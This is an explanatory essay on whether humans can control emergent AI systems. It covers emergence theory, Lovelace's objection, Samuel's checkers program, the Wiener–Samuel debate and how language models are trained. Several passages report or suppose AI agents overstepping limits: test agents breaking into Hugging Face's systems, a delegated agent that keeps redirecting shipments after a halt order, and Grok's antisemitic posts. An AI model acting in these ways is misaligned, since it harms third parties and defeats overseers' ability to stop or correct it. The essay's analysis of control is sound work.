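# Can humans control a creation that exceeds the sum of its parts?

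## What do "more than the sum of its parts" and "control" mean?

Emergence occurs when the parts of a system interact to produce properties or behaviour that the parts lack on their own. Conductivity, for example, is a property of a copper wire and not of any single electron in it. Similarly, trading in a market produces a price that no trader chose, and an ant colony can overpower an animal that would brush off any one ant.

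People build such systems too, and artificial intelligence is now the leading example. Engineers train a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text, the basis of today's AI assistants) rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. The training procedure automatically adjusts the numbers inside the network until its scores improve, and the engineers then test the result. Many of these models now work as agents, which act through software tools over many steps, often with little supervision. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking.

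Much of the disagreement about whether humans can control a creation that exceeds the sum of its parts comes from the wording. "Exceed" has at least three meanings here, and "control" can mean anything from shutting the creation down to dictating its every move.

### Exceeding the parts, the program and the maker

A staircase lamp has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, and it is on when the two switches are in different positions. Neither switch alone determines whether the lamp is on, so the behaviour belongs to the circuit, and the whole exceeds its parts. But the circuit does exactly what the electrician wired it to do, and nothing that the electrician could not do by hand with a single switch.

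A simple spam filter exceeds its program instead. The programmer writes a procedure for counting words in the messages that a user throws away, and after a few weeks the filter holds the word "yacht" heavily against a message. No line of the program mentions yachts; that rule came from the mail. Yet the filter only adds up a score for each word, so its verdict is quite literally the sum of its parts, and the programmer could have drawn up the same list with a pencil. (Whether this really counts as exceeding a program is an old dispute, which goes back to Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.)

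A crowbar can shift a stone that the blacksmith who forged it cannot move by hand, so it exceeds its maker's abilities. It does not exceed the sum of its parts, because it is a single piece of steel with no program and no interacting parts.

AI systems often do all three at once, which is why the meanings are easy to confuse. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that works out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, has predicted more than 200 million structures, according to the UN panel. Its skill lies in the network as a whole, came from data, and is beyond what any biochemist can match. People don't worry about losing control of AlphaFold, though, because it outputs structures and takes no actions. At a conference in late 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a narrower worry, about a creation more powerful than its maker. The Hindustan Times reported his question: "How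 do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" It would apply even to a machine that had a single part and followed its program exactly.

### Weak and strong emergence

The idea of emergence is older than computers. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways causes combine. Two forces pushing a ball produce a motion we can compute by adding them. Hydrogen and oxygen produce water, whose properties look nothing like a sum of those of the two gases. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Emergent Properties* gives the terms "homopathic" for the additive kind of law and "heteropathic" for the other, and explains that heteropathic laws supplement the basic laws of physics without overruling them.

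According to the same entry, the philosopher C. D. Broad gave the most developed version of this British school's view. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad called a property emergent if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts, taken separately and in other combinations. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers, who could work out the structure of an ammonia molecule but could never deduce what ammonia smells like. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bond, the sort of deduction Broad had thought impossible. This weakened chemistry as an example of emergence, but the smell of ammonia is harder to deduce.

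The physicist Philip Anderson revived the subject in 1972 with a short article, "More Is Different", that made a more modest claim. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the world from them. For instance, the equations of quantum mechanics treat left and right alike, and a small molecule such as ammonia flips back and forth between its two mirror-image forms, yet a sugar molecule from a living thing keeps one form permanently. Explaining large systems requires new concepts, which people usually find by observing those systems.

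In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of emergence. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent when those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Bedau (1997) introduced the term for the weak kind in *Weak Emergence* and defined it more sharply. On that definition, a system's state is weakly emergent if it follows from the starting state and the rules but can be derived only by simulation, which means working through the steps. Bedau called this kind of emergence "innocent" because it does not require belief in new forces.

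The standard illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It is played on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. The only rules are that, at every tick, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, any other live cell dies, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, re-forms every four ticks one square further along the diagonal, so it travels although no cell moves. Another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 ticks to settle down. No known formula gives that number from the starting shape and the rules, so the way to find it is to run the pattern.

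A digital computer is the same kind of thing on a larger scale. Each of its steps follows from the program, the stored numbers and the input, so an engineer with a complete record could run it again and get the same behaviour. In practice the record is never complete. Models draw random numbers, the timing of thousands of chips varies, and an agent on the internet meets conditions that don't recur. But these are gaps in the record, not evidence of strong emergence. A computer's behaviour would be strongly emergent only if it departed from what the computer's steps produce, with no fault in the hardware, and nobody has shown a case of that. Chalmers's one candidate for strong emergence is conscious experience, which would concern what it is like to be a machine, if it is like anything, rather than what the machine does. So nearly every claim that an AI system has "emergent" abilities is a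 claim about weak emergence.

Science can in principle explain all of this behaviour, but controlling it is harder if simulation is the only way to learn what a system will do. Someone then has to let the behaviour happen first, preferably in a setting where it can do no harm.

Chalmers's wording makes emergence depend on the observer, because what is unexpected to a beginner may be obvious to an expert. Bedau's definition avoids this problem better. Someone who has watched the R-pentomino a hundred times is no longer surprised by it, but deriving its fate from the rules still means going through 1,103 ticks. Bedau accordingly presents weak emergence as objective in the later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others that a definition based on what can be derived is still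 a definition about knowledge. They have a point, since "only by simulation" often means "by no other method that anyone has found so far", and someone could still find a shortcut. Weak emergence is therefore provisional in many cases, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone is surprised.

### Two coins and one bit

Surprise plays no part in defining emergence if emergence is something to measure. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system has synergy, which is information about an outcome that is available from several parts together but from none of them alone.

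The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between a part A and an outcome Y, written I(A;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about Y. For two parts, the method that Riedl and Rosas favour (partial information decomposition) splits the total into four amounts that cannot be negative:

I(A,B;Y) = Redundant + Unique to A + Unique to B + Synergistic

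Redundant information is available from either part, so the information A alone gives about Y is the redundant information plus whatever is unique to A, or I(A;Y) = Redundant + Unique to A. The same holds for B.

Now toss two fair coins, and let the outcome be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. Before anyone looks, the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is one bit of uncertainty. Suppose coin A lands heads. Coin B may still be either, so the outcome is still fifty-fifty, and coin A has given 0 bits. Coin B alone gives 0 bits for the same reason. Look at both and the outcome is certain, so together they give 1 bit. Since the redundant and unique amounts have to add up to zero for each coin, and none can be negative, all of them are zero. The entire bit is synergy. (The staircase lamp works by the same rule, with switches for coins.)

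Other rules divide the information differently:

| How the outcome arises | Unique (bits) | Redundant (bits) | Synergistic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies coin A and ignores coin B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The coins always land alike, and it copies them | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is 1 when the coins differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It is 1 only when both coins land heads | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The synergy in the bottom row depends on how we define redundancy. Either coin alone gives 0.31 bits and both give 0.81, but those figures supply only three equations for four unknowns, so we need a rule for redundancy. The table uses a common one, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts and gives a synergy of 0.50. But the coins are independent of each other, so one could equally argue that they have nothing in common. Redundancy is then zero, each coin has 0.31 bits to itself, and the synergy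 drops to 0.19. Riedl and Rosas concede that the rival measures rest on requirements that partly contradict each other, and that none is best in every case. The exclusive-or case avoids this problem because redundancy can't exceed the smaller individual amount, which is zero there.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The number of separate terms grows so fast that the full calculation is intractable for six or more parts, and a language model has vastly more. Researchers get around this by measuring pairs or triplets, or by computing one summary figure, but these shortcuts lose information. For example, suppose three coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 when an odd number land heads. Any two coins give 0 bits of information about the outcome and all three give 1 bit, so a search through pairs would find no synergy even though all the information is synergistic.

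For systems that run over time, Riedl and Rosas describe a test that is easier to compute. It takes the information that the present state of the whole gives about its own future state, and subtracts the information that each part gives about that future state. A positive result indicates synergy. A negative result is hard to interpret because the test can subtract the same information more than once. If ten parts all carry the same single bit, that bit is subtracted ten times, for a score of minus nine, which could hide real synergy elsewhere in the system. Riedl and Rosas apply this approach to the insides of language models and to teams of AI agents, but the theory leaves open what counts as a part. In a language model, a part could be a single artificial neuron or a whole layer, and the result may depend on the choice.

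Synergy does not measure how easily people can control a system. The staircase lamp is as synergistic as a two-part system can be, yet anyone who can see it has complete control of it from either switch. A person at the foot of the stairs does not need to know how the upper switch is set, because if the lamp is off, they can flip their own switch to turn it on. If they were blindfolded, they could not tell whether flipping the switch would turn the lamp on or off, even though the circuit would be the same. Riedl and Rosas also note that the failure of a single element can disrupt synergy, a weakness that redundancy lacks. This is a problem for people who rely on the system, but it can help someone who wants to stop it.

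### What counts as control

Control is the ability to bring a system's behaviour within chosen limits and keep it there. It comes in degrees:

- Stopping a system means ending its activity, including whatever it has set going elsewhere.
- Confining it means keeping it inside a boundary while it runs, whatever it does in there.
- Steering it means choosing the goal and leaving the route to the system.
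- Directing it in detail means fixing every step.

A rider can steer a horse to the next village without deciding where each hoof lands, and a fence can confine the horse without a rider. These degrees of control don't follow a strict order. Engineers cannot stop a large river, but their embankments confine it most of the time. The creator of a weakly emergent system largely lacks detailed control from the start, because a person who must run the system to learn its next thousand steps did not choose those steps. That loss is tolerable, and employers accept it every day with their employees.

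Control is also different from prediction and from understanding. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but can't control them. Brewers controlled fermentation for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees without predicting when someone will open a window, because it measures the temperature and corrects any error. The thermostat is the best reason to think that unpredictable systems can be controllable, but it works only if the error is detectable, the heater is strong enough, and a few minutes of cold do no lasting harm. Where a single mistake is irreversible, correction comes too late, so someone has to predict the mistake to prevent it.

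*How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes two strands of AI safety research, which differ on where control should come from. One works on alignment, which means making a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend. The other works on external control and security, which means limits that should hold even if the system's aims are wrong. Perfect alignment would leave little need for external limits, and good enough limits would make a badly aligned system tolerable, but neither exists yet for the most capable agents.

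The definition of failure also matters in law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that "loss of control" already appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The UN panel offered its own definition in September 2026 in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which examines an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, describes loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop ...".

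The verbs "direct", "constrain" and "stop" correspond closely to steering, confining and stopping. In ordinary English, "cannot direct, constrain or stop" means that all three have failed, so a system that ignores its instructions but still has a working off switch would not qualify. If the loss of any one were enough, many current agents would already qualify. "Reliably" sets a high standard for control. People halted the agents in the Hugging Face incident, but the panel holds that this does not guarantee they could halt more capable ones.

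The definition sets no time limit, and it probably should. An op-ed in Eurasia Review, *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026), proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time that the task allows. Its example is a military logistics system whose operator orders a halt. The main screen confirms the order, but a second software agent, to which the first had delegated work, keeps redirecting shipments until it is too late to cancel them. By that standard, the summer's incident looks worse than the eventual halt suggests. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side six days later, on 19 July.

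## Can a machine do more than it was programmed to do?

In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last of them, Note G, she warned readers not to expect too much of it. She wrote that the Engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it would help people with what they already knew.

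People still quote Lovelace to settle arguments about computers, but the remark can mean at least four different things:

- A machine's output always follows from its program and its input.
- A machine never does anything that its programmer did not foresee.
- A machine never does anything better than its programmer could.
- A machine never pursues anything that its programmer did not intend.

The claim about program and input is true. The other three are false, and the true one is much less reassuring than it sounds.

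### What follows from program and input

The true claim has an exact form in algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The theory measures the information in a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros contain very little information, because "print 0 a million times" is a complete description. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, because no description of it is much shorter than the record itself.

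Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest description of x, in some fixed programming language. If a program p turns an input d into an output x, then

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c

The proof uses one way to describe x, which is to describe p, describe d, and add the instruction "run the program on the input". That instruction has the same length, c, for every program and every input. (Each description has to show where it ends, so that the computer can tell them apart.) The shortest description of x may be shorter than this one, but it can't be longer.

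So a thousand-bit program with no input cannot print a typical record of a million coin tosses. Any random numbers the program draws count as input, as do the user's messages and any text or games it learns from. On this reading Lovelace was right, and her claim holds for every later machine too.

But information in this sense has little to do with how surprising or useful an output is. Take a row of cells, each filled or empty, and a rule for producing the next row. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both empty, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied such cellular automata in the 1980s, numbered this one Rule 30. Starting from one filled cell, it gives:

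```
row 0    . . . . # . . . .
row 1    . . . # # # . . .
row 2    . . # # . . # . .
row 3    . # # . # # # # .
row 4    # # . . # . . . #
```

Rule 30, a simple cellular automaton, produces a growing triangle of filled and empty cells. The left side settles into regular stripes, but the middle column, which begins filled, filled, empty, filled, filled, looks random. Stephen Wolfram's program Mathematica used that column for years as a source of random numbers. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether there is a real shortcut for computing its nth cell.

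Yet the first million cells of that column contain almost no information. The rule takes eight bits to specify, one for each possible arrangement of a cell and its two neighbours. The starting row is a single filled cell, and the number 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits. A short program that runs such rules completes the description. Computing the cells from this description the obvious way takes about a trillion cell updates. Rule 30 is weakly emergent, like the Game of Life, and this is consistent with the bound.

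The bound doesn't limit skill either. A perfect checkers player can be described by the rules of the game and an instruction to follow every line of play to its end and pick the move that does best against the best replies. A competent programmer could write this description in a page or two and still lose at checkers, despite having all the information that defines perfect play. Even a cellular automaton could play perfectly, since Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, a close relative of Rule 30, can carry out any computation if someone sets up the starting row suitably.

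### Surprise is not the same as originality

Turing (1950) explained why simple rules can surprise the people who wrote them. In the paper, which proposed what is now the Turing test, he first defended Lovelace, writing that she had described the machines she knew about. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark did not rule out machines that learn. He then considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines frequently surprised him, often because he had done a calculation carelessly or not at all.

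Turing was making a serious point, though the remark sounds like a joke at his own expense. He thought the objection rested on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. Someone can know Rule 30, for example, without knowing its thousandth row.

Turing also described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not yet tried. This unpredictability differs from Rule 30's because Turing could work out any output by going through the program, while someone who saw only the outputs would struggle to predict the next one.

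The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix objects that Lovelace wrote about whether a machine can "originate" anything, while Turing answered about whether it can surprise us. She argues in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* that surprise is a poor guide to originality, since rainbows surprise people too. Her main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in one game astonished experts and made them rethink their strategy. Delacroix grants this but holds that the move needed only "operational" autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division. In her view, originating something takes creative autonomy, which she describes in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) as the ability to question and change rules or conventions.

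She is right about the substitution. Turing's careless sums show that his expectations were wrong but nothing about the machine. But her own standard is demanding. A person who finds a brilliant move at Go has also only chosen among the legal moves, yet most people would call the move original.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's word into a test, the Lovelace test, which Marks (2022) describes in *Machines with Minds?*. A machine passes if its designer cannot explain how it produced something, provided the process is repeatable and the result did not come from a hardware fault. Marks, an engineer, concludes that no AI has passed. In Marks's view, AlphaGo failed because it only did what its programmers had trained it to do, but it would have passed if it had started insulting its opponent without being programmed to.

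But his test has changed from "the designer cannot explain it" to "the code does not allow it". No working computer can do what its code does not allow, so failing the new test shows nothing distinctive about AlphaGo. The original test is more interesting because it depends on what counts as an explanation. AlphaGo's engineers could replay every multiplication that led to move 37 and still be unable to give a Go player a reason for it.

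An unforeseen action is a problem for whoever has to control the machine, whether or not the machine deserves credit for originality.

### How a program can outplay its author

A pocket calculator does sums better than the engineer who designed it, but it uses a method the engineer knows. It is harder to see how a program could make better *choices* than its author, when the author wrote the rules for choosing.

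Turing's answer was that a machine could learn. He proposed to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. He argued that a machine could change its own rules without paradox because the basic rules would stay fixed while less important ones changed, and he compared this with the Constitution of the United States. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil.

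Turing also noticed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Teaching therefore takes either a great many lessons or another channel, and Turing suggested giving the machine orders in a symbolic language.

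W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, answered yes in his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" The designer need not know the good moves, only how to build a machine that produces random variations and selects among them by their results. By selecting, as evolution does, the machine can find good moves its designer didn't know. Ashby (1956) extended the idea to intelligence in general, arguing that the hard part is choosing the right answer from the many that are easy to produce, so a machine that does the choosing can amplify its builder's intelligence.

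Suppose someone wants the shortest round trip through ten towns. There are 181,440 possible trips, and few people could pick the shortest by eye. But a programmer who can add up distances can write a program that repeatedly shuffles the towns, measures each trip, and keeps the shortest found so far. The programmer tells the program how to measure a trip, and the program finds one that the programmer didn't know.

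Chance is less important here than Ashby's answer suggests. Turing gave the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine that counts up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on its 31st try, without any randomness. Random trials are useful when there are too many possibilities to list or when good ones are clustered in places that a systematic search reaches late. With either method, the test selects the answer, and the effort depends on the number of trials. If one candidate in a million is good enough, random search needs a million tries on average, which is far too many for a person but takes a computer little time.

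In chess or checkers, a move is good if it helps to win, which may only become clear much later. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on this problem from the early 1950s. His checkers program looked a few moves ahead, gave each resulting position a score, and worked backwards on the assumption that each side would choose its best move. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the difference in the number of pieces and the freedom to move.

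The program learned in two ways. In rote learning, it stored positions with their scores so that it could use the earlier search when a position came up again. This worked slowly but steadily, and best in the opening and the endgame. At first, though, the program did not favor quick wins over slow ones, so it could take longer than necessary to win. According to notes on the paper, Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move between the current position and the one scored. The program then took the shortest path to a win and delayed a loss as long as it could.

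The other method, which Samuel called generalization learning, adjusted the weights. Suppose the program scores a position at +4, mainly because its pieces can move freely, but looking further ahead lowers the score to −2. The second score reflects more of the game, so the program reduces the weight on free movement. The program played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed, and when the learning version won, the copy received the winner's weights.

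In 1959, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features that might matter. He did not know how much each feature should count, or whether it should count for or against a position. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* also notes that the program began beating its creator quite early on.

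Samuel's learning method produced better-than-average play, however, not mastery. The program's most famous victory, over Robert Nealey in 1962, was less impressive than it looked. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* re-examines the game using Chinook, a far stronger checkers program of the 1990s. The position was a draw until Nealey blundered. Samuel's program then made a terrible mistake that should have allowed Nealey to escape with a draw, but he missed it. Still, the program only has to beat Samuel to show that a program can outplay its author.

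According to *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, set out three conditions under which a machine can do more than it was programmed to do: all the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous criterion scores moves as better or worse, and the machine can adjust its play to score higher. Checkers meets all three conditions, unlike running a hospital.

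### Answers that nobody had

Mathematics nearly meets Wiener's conditions when proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This allowed an unusually clean test of whether a machine can go beyond what its makers know.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them, and in August 2026 he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open. He chose those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. The research organisation Epoch AI then gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had an offline library of mathematics papers, but no internet access or human help.

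As Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports, four of the models solved nothing. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3 per cent. Epoch also made further attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and various set-ups, and these brought the total to five:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
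| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Branching patterns that a dense network must contain | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How dense a network can be without a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

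Only problems 74 and 126 count towards the official score. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the official run, but Epoch left it out because the attempt cost more than $300 at the model's actual prices.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős asked how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set add up to the same total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both meet this condition, but the second has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra's got the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes by using enough numbers, so the conjecture is false.

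The successes were rare and not always cheap. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and 172 of them, on 56 other problems, produced nothing. The scores may understate the model's mathematical ability, because a correct argument can take a great deal of work to write in Lean. An OpenAI model had solved an earlier Erdős problem, and the ordinary proof took 18 pages while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

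It is harder to judge how new the ideas are. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) caution that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts may need time to distinguish a significant new idea from repackaged work. While trying to understand the disproof of problem 1, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. These include solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Most of this work took place outside Epoch's fixed budget, so the 17 can't be compared directly with the original 2.

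Even the original result refutes Lovelace's suggestion that machines only help us with what we already know. Nobody at OpenAI, or anywhere else, knew that Erdős's conjecture was false, so nobody could have put the answer in. The information bound still holds, because a very short program could list all possible Lean proofs in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first that settled problem 1. That program would eventually find an answer, but it would almost certainly still be running when the sun burned out, whereas Astra's quicker successful attempt took 27 hours.

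People still chose the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. Delacroix's distinction applies more strongly here than it did to AlphaGo.

### Wiener, Samuel and the literal-minded machine

None of these machines did anything its makers would have objected to. In 1960, Wiener and the programmer whose checkers program he had used as evidence debated in the journal *Science* whether a machine can pursue something its makers did not intend.

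Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and be dangerous as a result. He thought programmers had already lost completely effective control of the checkers programs that beat them. His main worry was that even if people can eventually understand whatever a machine does, they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished.

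An off switch would not solve this, because an operator who is able to stop a machine may not know when to do so. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. He concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a military machine, trained on war games, that might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

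Samuel replied that September, "A machine is not a genie" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

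Samuel was right that a machine has no wishes that predate its construction. Wiener had argued that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, and gave the example of the clever Greek slave who came to dominate his Roman master. But unlike a checkers program, the slave had a life and interests before anyone bought him. Wiener also overstated the importance of losing at checkers. Samuel could not dictate his program's moves and still win, but he had chosen its goal and could stop it whenever he liked, and it could only play checkers.

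Samuel's claim that "nothing comes out" of a machine that was not "put in" is correct about information, provided that "put in" covers everything the program learns from. But it is wrong about skill, because his own checkers program beat him with weights that he had not put in and could not have, since he did not know what they should be.

On the question of purpose, Wiener had the better argument, and Samuel's own wording shows why. A machine's purpose is the one specified in advance, which may not be what the programmer had in mind. The genies of folklore are dangerous precisely because they do what they are told. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy. Everything that came out of that factory had been put in. (It is a weak example of machines being too fast for us,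 since the owner had six months in which to visit the warehouse. He lacked information more than time.)

Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" can cause even more trouble. Marks describes a simulation that he and a colleague made for the US Office of Naval Research, in which "bullies" hunted "dweebs" around a closed room. They had a program search for the rules of behaviour that kept at least one dweeb alive longest. In the winning solution, a single dweeb led all the bullies round in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies finally killed it, the rest scattered until another took its place. The programmers had written no instruction about sacrifice, but sacrificing individuals turned out to be a good way to meet their goal of keeping the group alive. Marks insists, correctly, that the program did exactly what it was written to do, but its solution would not have satisfied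 someone who cared about each dweeb.

Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and complained about people who blamed the computer for "man's failings". It may well be fair to blame the factory owner for the bottles, but doing so does not stop the production line.

Samuel's argument also relied on a programmer having written the rules that produced any subsidiary intentions. He chose the features in his checkers program himself, and he could print their weights on a single sheet and read them. Training a language model produces billions of numbers that nobody can read this way, so they could encode an aim that nobody intended or wrote down.

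## Does training give AI models abilities and aims that nobody put in?

Developers find out what a language model can do by testing it after training. They have found abilities that nobody taught separately, such as adding three-digit numbers, and hostile behaviour that nobody asked for.

### How developers train a language model

Developers first choose an architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, what calculation each layer performs, and how many adjustable numbers (weights) it contains. They start the weights at random values. They also collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

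Training then repeats one small procedure over trillions of tokens of text. The program feeds the network a passage, such as "She put the kettle on the", and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the next token is "stove" and the network gave it a probability of 0.10. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.50, the loss would have been about 0.7. The program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

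This stage, called pre-training, produces a network that continues documents but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a web page might. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, quotes OpenAI researchers as saying that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

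Developers try to close the gap with more training. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, continues the same procedure on examples of good answers. In the second, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The second stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each.

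Developers choose the architecture, the text and the scoring, but training sets the weights and, through them, the rules the model follows. Training strengthens any behavior that lowers the loss, whether or not anyone had thought of it. Ashby's chess machine would also have worked by selection, but it had to wait for useful variations to arise by chance, whereas training calculates which way to move each weight.

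This is why people say that developers "grow" these models. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from a research institute that wants the race to superintelligence halted, uses the word and cites Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, after xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, the chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. Musk complained that changing the instructions had not worked because the problem lay in the underlying model. The memo concludes that engineers can only patch such faults by trial and error. That is a little strong, since a company can also retrain the model on different text. The outburst also did not come from training alone, since it followed an instruction that xAI wrote.

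### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models got bigger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a well-known example from a test of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

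Those three figures are weaker evidence of a jump than they look. The last model is more than 13 times the size of the one before it, and the figures include no models between those sizes, so the increase could have been sudden or gradual.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made a more general objection in 2023. They argued that the scoring creates many of the jumps. Consider a task with ten steps, marked right only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

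| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 is a big improvement in the model, but it adds only 11 points to the score. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 is half as big an improvement but adds 49 points. At 0.50, a test of 200 such tasks would most likely record no successes, and a researcher would think the model had learned nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that give credit for partial success, several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly improved smoothly instead.

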